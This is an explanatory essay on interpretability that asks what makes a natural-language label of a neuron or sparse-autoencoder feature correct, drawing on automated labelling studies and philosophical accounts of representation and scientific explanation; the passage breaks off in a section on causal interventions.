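# What makes a natural language description of a model component count as correct

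## Neurons, features and how their descriptions are made

A description, or label, is a short phrase in ordinary language that researchers attach to one part of an AI model to state what that part responds to or does. Typical labels are "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s". Labeling is part of interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Training sets a network's millions or billions of numbers automatically and leaves no documentation of what its parts do, so researchers use labels to try to supply some afterwards. Most of the work concerns language models, which take in text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A component is any part of a model that gets a label, usually a neuron or a feature.

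### Neurons and features

A language model is a stack of layers, each containing a block of neurons. For every token, a neuron takes a weighted sum of numbers from earlier in the network, passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function and outputs a single number, its activation. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as having fired whenever its activation is positive.

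GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI model with which automated labelling of language models became popular, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons in each. The activations of one layer at one token therefore form a vector of 6,400 numbers, which is a point in a space where each neuron is one axis. Each neuron also multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the product to the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and updates (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

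Some neurons are hard to label because they respond to several unrelated ideas. The most famous example, from early work on image models, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network has more ideas to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each idea as a direction across many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few of the ideas appear in any one passage. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023) compared this with compressed sensing, where sparsity lets an engineer recover the components of a mixed signal. On this view, labels should describe the directions, called features, rather than the neurons, which several features share.

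To find the directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network. It takes an activation vector $x$, turns it into a much longer list $z$, and tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. In the notation of Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*:

$$z = \sigma(xW_{\text{enc}} + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = zW_{\text{dec}} + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching row of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. Suppose only features 12 and 907 are active, at 3 and 1.5. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is then three times the direction of feature 12, plus one and a half times the direction of feature 907, plus a constant. The function $\sigma$ turns small values into exact zeros. Training minimises

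$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction, the second counts the non-zero entries of $z$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for each of them. Without that penalty the autoencoder could smear every vector over thousands of features, and there would be little reason to expect any one of them to have a describable meaning. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, worked with dictionaries of 16,000 to 262,000 features, of which only a few dozen were active on a given token.

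Researchers again disagree about whether neurons are the wrong thing to label. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation as separate poles. He estimates that about 90 percent of the poles in one modern language model have a single main job, and offers this as a working hypothesis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a judge model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the alternative passages were random text, which is easy to distinguish. The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by counting how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions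 almost unchanged. The smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. So explaining a single prediction may require a great many labels, even if every neuron has one plain job. For now, researchers label both neurons and features, using much the same method.

### From passages to a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later work follows, in which one language model describes the components of another. According to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly every neuron activated on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activations and gave them to GPT-4, the explainer, as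 a list of tokens with the activation beside each one. GPT-4 then wrote a short phrase describing the neuron.

The layout of that list can also affect how highly the descriptions are rated. Lee and colleagues tried showing the explainer the plain excerpt followed by its most active tokens. Five of the authors then rated the descriptions without knowing which layout had produced each one. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the new layout raised the average rating from about 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5, but with GPT-4 the two layouts were rated about the same.

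The procedure for features is the same, except that the activations come from an autoencoder. Paulo and colleagues collected feature activations over ten million tokens of mostly web text. For each feature, they gave their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each, with markers around the active tokens and the activations listed underneath. They prompted it to write one concise description of the pattern, without listing alternatives. In their example, the feature activated on passages including "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change", adding that such words often indicate a return, a reversal or a shift.

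That phrase is sensible, but broader than those three passages require. Marching forward is also moving in a direction, but examples of retreating or circling back don't show whether "marched forward" would activate the feature. The explainer couldn't check this because it received only passages on which the feature was active.

The choice of passages matters at least as much. Paulo and colleagues labelled one feature twice. Given only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the explainer produced a label about the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Given passages from the feature's whole range of activation, it produced a wider label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. A second model, given only the label, correctly sorted 93 percent of passages into activating and non-activating with the wider label, against 74 percent with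 the narrow one. For another feature in the same paper, the full range produced the worse label. The strongest passages yielded a clear label about food and leftovers, with which the second model sorted 89 percent of passages correctly. The full range yielded a vague remark about tokens near prepositions and articles, and accuracy was 54 percent, which is close to guessing.

In the 131,000-feature dictionaries for the model Gemma 2 9B, an average of 15 percent of features per layer never activated on the ten million tokens, so there were no passages to show the explainer. Each passage is only 32 tokens long, so Paulo and colleagues expect the method to do badly on features that track something over a longer stretch of text.

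The results are published in public catalogues, the best known of which is Neuronpedia. Its page for feature 4538 in one layer of GPT-2 small has labels from two explainers. GPT-3.5's label describes keywords for the characters and franchise of the Marvel Cinematic Universe, while GPT-4o mini's describes references to it. It is hard to tell from the labels whether a passage that names a character but not the films fits both. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) repeats earlier advice to treat automated labels only as hypotheses about the concept behind a feature, which seems right given how they are produced.

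Passages show when a component is active. To learn what it does, researchers commonly intervene on it through ablation or steering. Ablation removes a component's contribution, typically by setting its activation to zero, to see how the output changes. Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert layers of the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Steering raises a component's activation while the model is writing, to push the text in some direction. To steer with an SAE feature, Jørgensen and Hansen fix its activation at a chosen value, decode the altered list of feature activations, add back what the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, and run the rest of the model on the result.

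### Scale, and the price of a wrong label

Bills and colleagues published labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of the work that most of the labels were poor. Only about 1,000 reached 0.8 on a score that compares a neuron's real activations with those GPT-4 predicts from the label. Autoencoders have since produced far more features than anyone could label by hand. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* reported 16 million features in a single model, and Paulo and colleagues labelled millions across two open models. Their setup writes labels for about 200 dollars per million features. By the same paper's estimates, checking the labels by having Llama 70B use them to sort passages costs 5,880 dollars per million features, about thirty times as much.

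Most people who rely on labels are researchers who need to pick a few components from a very large number. Shone and Dunlap, in work for Anthropic's fellowship programme, chose neurons partly by their automated descriptions and used them to detect harmful text, steer models, and help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. To steer a model, researchers typically filter a dictionary of features and then confirm their choice with a steering experiment. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) points out that this routine does not generally separate features for abstract ideas from features tied to particular tokens.

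Poorly chosen features and labels can make a whole method look bad. AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether steering can work a given concept into a model's answers while the answers stay fluent and on task. Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs, but they had taken their SAE features and labels from Neuronpedia. Jørgensen and Hansen instead labelled features with the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their own posts, such as "baseball", looking for features that were active on most posts with a tag and on few without it. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a standard method of light retraining, though still less well than a plain written instruction. The improvement can't be credited to the labels alone, because Jørgensen and Hansen also screened features for their effect on the output and tuned the steering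 strength for each one separately. But they report that the features had a surprisingly strong effect in line with their labels even when selected using only the interpretability-based criteria.

Editing a model by its feature labels can have the opposite of the intended effect. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to remind people more often that it is an AI, finds a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer" and turns it up. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports this experiment on a small Qwen model. Without steering, 87.5 percent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a middling strength, the model spoke like a contemplative philosopher instead of giving the disclaimer, and at the highest strength none of its answers contained one. Some of this is probably damage from steering a small model so hard,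 because only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. Still, a developer who trusted the label would have got fewer disclaimers.

Labels also mislead by leaving things out. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama model that adds the token "John" for two unrelated questions, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label does not mention John, so anyone who searched a catalogue for the source of that word would miss the neuron.

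The "self-disclaimer" label and the label that omits "John" both came from passages that activated the component, and they may summarise those passages well even if the first seems false and the second seems incomplete. Whether they are correct depends on what a label has to get right, and there are at least four possible answers. The first is that a label is correct if someone who knows only the label can predict which inputs will activate the component, and how strongly. The second is that it is correct if it predicts how the model's output will change when someone ablates or steers the component. The third is that it is correct if people who have it do better at the task they wanted it for, such as choosing a feature to edit or finding a hidden behaviour. The fourth is that it is correct if stating the label and then recording everything it fails to predict takes fewer bits than doing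 the same with any rival description.

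## What a description claims about a component

Readers can't judge whether a label such as "years" is correct until they decide what it claims about the component. It could mean that the component is active when a text mentions years, that it makes the model write about years, that the model relies on it to work out dates, or that it represents years. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, make a similar distinction for sentiment. A feature may predict a text's sentiment, help to steer it, or mediate the model's own judgement of it, and each claim needs a different test.

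For a component c and a label X, the four claims are:

1. The input claim: c is active on all inputs that fit X, and on no others.
2. The output claim: raising the activation of c makes the model's output more about X, and does so more than raising some other component would.
3. The use claim: when the model performs a task that depends on X, it relies on the information about X that c carries.
4. The representation claim: c stands for X, in a sense that allows c to be wrong about whether X is present.

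*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition but promotes war-related output. "Business competition" is therefore roughly true as a claim about the feature's input and false as a claim about its output, while the reverse holds for "war". The two are connected because the feature makes the model more likely to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

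The input claim can also be true when the use claim is false. Suppose a neuron is active on every mention of a year and nothing else, but the later layers multiply its contribution by weights close to zero. The neuron encodes years, but the model doesn't use it. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) adopt this distinction from earlier work in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They test for use by swapping a neuron's activation between two prompts that mention different years and checking whether the model's answer changes to match.

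Even a successful edit can mislead researchers about whether a model uses a feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a case, published by Makelov and colleagues in 2024, in which a direction $v = n + d$ in activation space has two parts. The part $n$ varies with the concept but has no effect on later computation. The part $d$ can strongly affect the output but is inactive on ordinary inputs. Copying the activation along $v$ from one input to another changes both parts, and the change in $d$ alters the answer. The researcher seems to have found where the model stores the concept, but the unedited model never got its answer that way. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may use a feature but have a second route to the same answer, so that ablating the feature changes nothing.

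### Labels as sets of strings

The input claim is the easiest of the four to make precise. One would naturally say that "years between 2000 and 2003" refers to four years, but a language model only ever receives strings of text. Huang and colleagues therefore let a description $E$ denote a set of strings, written $[\![E]\!]$. In this example the set contains "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", but also "the year before 2002" and every other way of picking out one of those years. It is infinite, so in an experiment they approximate it with a short list. They also need strings on which the label predicts no activation, such as "pizza". Let $Q$ be the collection of all the test strings, and $a(q)$ the neuron's activation on the string $q$. The label is true of the neuron if, for every $q$ in $Q$,

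$$a(q) > 0 \iff q \in [\![E]\!]$$

A neuron can break this condition in two ways. If it is inactive on "2001", "all" is false, which lowers precision, the share of strings in $[\![E]\!]$ that activate the neuron. If it is active on "pizza", "only" is false, which lowers recall, the share of activating strings that belong to $[\![E]\!]$. Real labels tend to fail in both ways. For example, GPT-4 labelled one neuron of GPT-2 XL "days of the week", but in tests by Huang and colleagues it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

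Under a strict reading of the definition, one exception among a million strings makes a label false. Huang and colleagues instead report precision and recall, which treats correctness as a matter of degree. That seems reasonable, but it leaves open how many exceptions a label can have before it is wrong.

If a label is a set of strings, two labels with the same set make the same claim. Suppose every sentence in a test collection ends with a full stop, and full stops occur nowhere else. "Full stops" and "the ends of sentences" then pick out the same tokens, so for any neuron, both labels are true or both are false. But the labels imply different things about how the neuron will treat a question mark, and only testing it on other strings can show which is right.

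### Where ordinary language resists

The definition assumes that a label has a definite set. Huang and colleagues ask which set belongs to one of GPT-4's labels, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". The set contains only the period if "specifically" narrows the phrase, but it also contains the question mark and the exclamation mark if "specifically" introduces the main example. If the neuron is active only on periods and a tester tries all three marks equally often, precision is 1 on the narrow reading and 1/3 on the broad one.

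More than 30 percent of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL contain the words "related to", which are even harder to interpret precisely. "Mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food, the ingredients of a pizza, or both. Another label concerns words "related to the prefix 'an'". It could mean every word that begins with those two letters, or words with a negative prefix, which might include "unhappy" but would exclude "answer".

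If a human colleague gave a vague description, we could ask what they meant. Automated labelling doesn't allow this, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal medium such as a programming language might work better. It would for spelling, since a very short program can check whether a word starts with "an". It is much less clear what a program for "pizza and related food items" would look like. The obvious candidate is another neural network that recognises the topic, but then that network would be vague instead. In their own experiments, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 supply the strings that fit each label, and they left ambiguous sentences out of the test. This is fair to the labels, but it also means that the test doesn't penalise vague ones.

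The threshold of zero in the definition is also a choice. Cammarata describes a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. If we replace the condition $a(q) > 0$ with $a(q) > t$, "the Titanic" may be an excellent label when $t$ is high. When $t$ is zero, that label fails the "only" requirement, and something like "sea voyages and the age of steam" fits better. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one main function depends partly on how weak an activation one counts. He is somewhat against using the same cut-off for every neuron, because he thinks we should trust each neuron's own range of activation. He may be right, but then each label needs to state its threshold, which labels in catalogues rarely do.

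A threshold of zero also excludes every negative activation, and negative activations matter in many recent models. Shone and Dunlap report that the Llama neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author does so through its negative activations. A negative activation reverses the neuron's output vector, and the reversed vector promotes "John". The neuron is inactive on both prompts by the definition above.

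Finally, the truth of an input claim depends on which texts are in $Q$. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite earlier findings that different datasets can yield inconsistent descriptions of the same feature. They also found inputs that activate features other researchers had considered dead because the features were never active on a particular corpus. They found these inputs by describing how the features affect the output and working backward from those descriptions.

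Part of the selection can happen inside the model. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. inneratom-ai found that neurons in these blocks look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective, which suggests that much of the selectivity comes from the sorting. A label might therefore be true of a neuron on the tokens it normally receives and false on all the others. Such a label is probably good enough for someone who wants to understand the model as it runs.

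### Representing and misrepresenting

People who write that a neuron "represents cats" usually mean more than that it is active on cats. But machine learning researchers have come to use the word very loosely, and Yetman (2025) complains in *Representation in large language models* that they apply it to practically any internal state between input and output. Philosophers of cognitive science use it more narrowly, for a state that stands in for a thing so that a system can take account of the thing through that state.

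The least this requires is that the state carry information about the thing, in the sense of mutual information:

$$I(X; A) = H(X) - H(X \mid A)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about whether X is present, and $H(X \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains after observing the activation $A$. If half of all passages mention cats, $H(X)$ is one bit. If a neuron is active on exactly those passages, knowing its activation removes all of that uncertainty, so the neuron carries one bit of information about cats. A neuron that is active on exactly the passages without cats also carries one bit of information about cats, but hardly anyone would label it "cats".

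Information is also far too common for carrying it to be enough for representation. Yetman's example is a map of Toronto, which carries information about the city's streets and about the ink available at the factory where it was printed. The map represents the streets and not the ink, because its owner uses it to find streets. Yetman proposes that a state represents X if four conditions hold: the state carries information about X, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables the system to behave robustly in matters concerning X, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The first condition is close to a weak form of the input claim and the others are close to the use claim, so on this view the representation claim doesn't add much to those two.

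Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, also requires information and use, and adds that a state must be able to misrepresent. In her invented example, the language model BERT judges whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that the model treated "waltzes" as a verb. People want this kind of explanation from labels, and it makes sense only if something inside the model can misrepresent a word's part of speech. For Harding, a state misrepresents when it causes the rest of the model to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks.

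Error is hard to account for. Suppose a neuron in an image model is active on every cat and on some foxes. It might mean "cat", so that its activation on foxes is an error, or it might mean "cat or fox of that sort", so that there is no error. The longer label is clearly better as an input claim, since it fits perfectly. But if a component's meaning can be a list of everything that activates it, no component can ever be in error. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, and it is the standard objection to the idea that a state represents whatever it correlates with.

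The philosopher Fred Dretske based his answer on learning. On his early view, a state means what it indicated while the system was learning, and errors become possible afterwards. He later held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can acquire this function by being recruited for it during learning. This approach suits neural networks fairly well because their training sets can be searched. If the training set held no foxes, the neuron learned to indicate cats, and its response to a fox is a mistake. If the set held plenty of foxes and the neuron was active on them throughout, the reading "cat or fox" is possible again. Jerry Fodor objected that the absence of foxes proves little, because a fox would have set off the same response if one had appeared during training.

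Ruth Millikan looked instead at what the rest of the system does with a state. A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves, but the habit survived because enough of those things were food. On her account, the frog's signal means food, and a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. What the cat neuron represents likewise depends on why training kept it. If later layers use it to raise the score for "cat", training kept it because that helped on images of cats, and it misrepresents when it is active on a fox. If they use it to detect pointed ears or fur, it is right about the fox as well, and the label "cat" is wrong.

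This suggests a test, which is to ablate the neuron and compare how the model's errors on cats and foxes change. If the model gets worse on cats and better on foxes, that favours the label "cat", with the foxes as mistakes. If it gets worse on both, the neuron was useful for both, and its label should cover both.

The test isn't decisive. Yetman points out that someone who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. In the same way, later layers could misuse a neuron that represents cats correctly. The result may also depend on which task is considered. Harding defines representation relative to a task and notes that language models are trained in several stages with different objectives, so a component might be correct relative to one objective and mistaken relative to another. Some philosophers would also deny that the neuron's response to the fox is an error if the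 neuron works as it always has and only the images are unusual.

Still, the cat neuron shows why the representation claim needs separate treatment. Each fox that activates the neuron counts against the label "cat" as a description of its inputs, but may not count against the claim that the neuron represents cats, since a neuron that represents cats could activate on a fox by mistake.

### Cats, cars and V shapes

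The image-model neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars is a harder case, because nobody thought its response to cars was an error in detecting cats. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons* gives what was long the standard interpretation, that cat faces and car fronts share no underlying feature. The best label would then be the disjunction "cat faces or fronts of cars".

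Cammarata now takes back this example, which he helped make famous. 高 (2026) reports his new account in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone. In that account, the neuron, 4e:55 in the model InceptionV1, detects V shapes. It activates on the pointed faces of foxes, jets of flame and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, and its activation is negative for round things such as balls and wheels.

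The old interpretation came from synthetic images that an algorithm had adjusted to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The training data contained many cats and dogs, and according to Cammarata, the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. His team constrained the algorithm to follow the activation paths of real images, and also looked at what suppressed the neuron most.

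If he is right, the old label fit the examples people had looked at but was false in general, because flames also activate the neuron and are neither cats nor cars. "V shapes" covers more of what activates the neuron, so it does better on "only". How well it does on "all" depends on how many V shapes leave the neuron inactive, and a list of striking examples that activate it doesn't show how many do not.

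Other neurons may really be mixtures, but superposition isn't the only possible cause. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* names three others. The simplest is that a network's features are at right angles to one another but don't line up with its neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two features along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). This isn't superposition, because there are as many neurons as features. But the first neuron responds to both features, so its only accurate label is a disjunction, even though each direction has a simple label.

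### Absorption and splitting

SAE features also have trouble with "all and only", though describing directions seems the natural remedy if neurons can be mixtures of this kind. One problem is absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in *A is for Absorption*, a study of how SAEs handle the first letters of words. They found features that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter but were inactive on some ordinary words that start with it. A feature for "starts with S" might be active on most such words but not on "short".

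This happens because SAE training penalises each active feature. Let $s$ be the direction for "starts with S", and let $r$ be everything else about the word "short", so that the activation to rebuild is $s + r$. A dictionary with separate features for $s$ and $r$ needs both to be active whenever "short" appears. If the second feature instead has the direction $s + r$, it can rebuild the activation alone while the feature for $s$ stays off. Both dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, but the second reduces the penalty from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. Training therefore favours the dictionary whose "short" feature has absorbed the first letter.

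As an input claim, "words starting with S" is then false of the first feature, because the feature doesn't fire on all such words. One could correct it to "words starting with S, except 'short'" and a few more exceptions, but these result from the autoencoder using fewer active features and have nothing to do with spelling. For the second feature, "the word 'short'" may pick out all and only the right inputs and still omit that the feature carries the information that the word starts with S. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that an inactive feature doesn't show that the information is missing from the model. Switching off the "starts with S" feature to remove that information from a model would leave it in place for "short".

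When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, a feature from the smaller one often splits into several narrower ones. Where the small dictionary has a "punctuation" feature, the larger one might have separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. All four labels can be true of their own features without settling whether the model itself has one feature here or three.

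*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues against the hope, held by many researchers, that a good enough autoencoder would settle such questions by finding canonical units, meaning a single complete list of features that don't divide any further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues inserted features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one and found that some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller list had been incomplete. They then trained another autoencoder on the feature directions of an existing one, and many of those features split into other features, which suggests that larger autoencoders contain compounds. A feature for Einstein, for instance, split into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

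"Einstein" can still be a good label, and someone can check it by testing whether the feature is active on all and only mentions of him. But "the model has an Einstein feature" is a claim about the model and a particular dictionary together, and another dictionary for the same model might have no such feature.

### Mixtures that share a job

Cammarata thinks researchers made a mistake when they began to replace neurons with learned features. He mainly argues that most apparently arbitrary mixtures come from a process he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and extends to related things, each of which can lead to others. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and after that "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic, although each step between them was small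 and sensible.

Some of the evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable. Cammarata reports that with later architectural improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of them are. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He says the small ones had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large network had several for particular kinds of car, rather than the neurons combining unrelated things that superposition would predict. According to 高, he also cut a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained from scratch. The 10 were still readable, and one of them detected the curves and rings that ten separate neurons had previously detected.

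For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata's audits of Qwen3-32B found that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles had one main job and about 7 percent had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand another 2 to 4 percent. Some of the apparent exceptions came from faults in the tools. The Titanic neuron, for example, seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool considered only the preceding text. Someone then noticed that in these cases the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

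Tigges and colleagues argue that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept, and that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity that shows up only in the computation they serve. They therefore describe neurons first by what they do in the network, and treat similarity among the activating texts as secondary. The "John" neuron, an example from other researchers, illustrates why. Its inputs include references to a password cracker and a Gospel, which have no topic in common, so a label for the inputs has to be a list. But the neuron does the same thing in both cases, so "adds 'John'" is enough to describe its function.

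There are two reasons to be careful with this reply. First, two things can share a history without sharing a meaning. "Iy" may have led to "do it yourself" by reasonable steps, but a person who knew only the label "iy" would never predict the phrase, so the input claim is still false and an accurate label still has to be a list. Second, the chain of resemblances may be invented in hindsight, since an ingenious observer can usually find one between almost any two things. Cammarata's best answer is that researchers can now watch neurons develop during training, so they needn't guess the chain. Even so, Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

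For many purposes, a neuron's mix of unrelated concepts may matter less than its list of inputs suggests. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. The rest of the text generally determines which concept a neuron contributes. A label that listed each concept with the context in which the neuron contributes it could be quite accurate.

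It seems unlikely, then, that every component has one correct description. "Business competition" and "war" are both right about the same feature, and only a longer phrase, such as "promotes talk of war in passages about business competition", covers both. Even for the input claim alone, the best label can change with the threshold and the test texts, and for SAE features the component itself depends on the size of the dictionary. Still, once a researcher has specified the component, claim, threshold and texts, many labels are plainly false. For example, "days of the week" is false of a neuron that is inactive on "Thursday".

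## Philosophical accounts of explanation applied to a neuron's description

A label can be true of a neuron without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species' plumage perfectly but doesn't explain why the birds have it. Philosophers of science mostly use "explanation" to mean an answer to why something happens, and they disagree about what such an answer must contain.

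Suppose an explainer has labelled a neuron, N, "active on French text", and the label is true as a claim about N's inputs. Someone gives the model a French passage, N is active, and the model continues the passage in French. We might want to know why N was active or why the model wrote French.

The label looks weak even as an answer to the first question, because it only lets us reply that N is active on French text in general. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation* (1989), recounts a similar case from Sylvain Bromberger. Someone asks why a certain live oak keeps its leaves in winter, and the reply is "All live oaks do!" Bromberger thought this reply rejects the question, since it denies that the tree is unusual. But if the questioner had been comparing the oak with a bare maple, "it's a live oak" would have been some help. Likewise, "the passage is French"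 distinguishes this passage from the English ones on which N is inactive. Whether that difference explains N's activity depends on the account of explanation.

### Laws, flagpoles and barometers

The modern debate began with Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* holds that explaining a phenomenon means deriving a description of it from general laws and particular conditions. For example, the mercury in a thermometer plunged into hot water first drops and then rises. This follows from the laws of how glass and mercury expand, together with the fact that the glass heats up first. The derivation must be logically valid and depend on at least one general law, and its premises must be testable and true.

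For N, the derivation is short:

- Law: N is active on all French text.
- Condition: this passage is French.
- Conclusion: N is active on this passage.

It is unclear whether the first line is a law. Hempel and Oppenheim wanted fundamental laws to hold everywhere and to mention no particular objects. Salmon shows why in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, using the example of apples in his refrigerator. They may all be yellow, but a red apple wouldn't turn yellow if he put it in there, and being in the refrigerator doesn't explain any apple's colour. A label for one neuron in one model also mentions a particular object. But it is more like a law than the statement about the apples in one respect, because neuron N would presumably become active if someone translated an English passage into French.

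Hempel and Oppenheim also accept laws that follow from more fundamental ones. Galileo's law of falling bodies mentions the earth, but they count it as explained because it follows from Newton's laws and the earth's mass and radius. N's label might similarly follow from the general arithmetic of neural networks and this network's weights. If so, it explains N's activation on their account. If it only happens to fit the passages someone collected, it is no better than the claim about the apples.

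This account offers the best philosophical support for the first standard, predicting activations. Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether the event is already known to have happened. In their view, an explanation is fully adequate only if someone who had it in time could have predicted the event.

They also required an explanation to be true, not just well supported by evidence. Otherwise, an explanation could be correct for years and then stop being correct when contrary evidence turned up, which they thought was a misuse of the word. By this rule, if N turns out to be inactive on French poetry, "active on all French text" was never a correct explanation, however well it matched N's activity on web pages. Hempel later allowed statistical laws if they make the outcome highly probable. "N is active on 95 percent of French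 passages" could then explain an activation, but "N is active on 30 percent of French passages" could not.

The best-known counterexamples are derivations that meet the conditions but explain nothing. We can derive the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun. We can also derive the height from the shadow's length and the angle, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Similarly, if N is active only on French text, we can derive from its activation that a passage is French, but the activation doesn't explain why the passage is French, since it didn't cause that.

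The barometer example matters more if we want to know why the model wrote French. A sharp drop in a barometer's reading lets us predict a storm, but atmospheric conditions cause both the drop and the storm. N could be like the barometer. Perhaps the French passage activates N and also, through different neurons, leads the model to continue in French. N's activity would then perfectly predict French output without explaining why the model produced it.

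A derivation can also include an irrelevant fact. All table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water, but the wand has nothing to do with it. Similarly, "active on French text that contains vowels" would predict N's activations about as well as the original label, because nearly all French text contains vowels. The mention of vowels is a defect in an explanation, even though it doesn't matter on a test of prediction.

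A defender of Hempel can reply that derivation from laws is necessary for explanation and that some further condition will solve the problems of direction and relevance. Michael Scriven doubted that derivation from laws is necessary. "My knee hit the desk and tipped over the inkwell" seems to explain the spill without any law, although Hempel answered that anyone who offers such an explanation tacitly claims that there is one. On the defender's view, a good label should still pass a test of prediction, but passing isn't enough to make it correct.

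Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make a related complaint about a newer method. One network turns an activation vector into English text, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text. If the rebuilding works, the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but it may still be wrong about what the activation does.

### Interventions and mechanisms

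Most philosophers trace the trouble with the flagpole and the barometer to causation. In James Woodward's account, which understands causation in terms of interventions, an explanation shows how the thing being explained would change if someone changed the factors cited. Lengthening the flagpole lengthens its shadow, but lengthening the shadow by moving a lamp doesn't change the pole, and pushing the barometer's needle down doesn't cause a storm.

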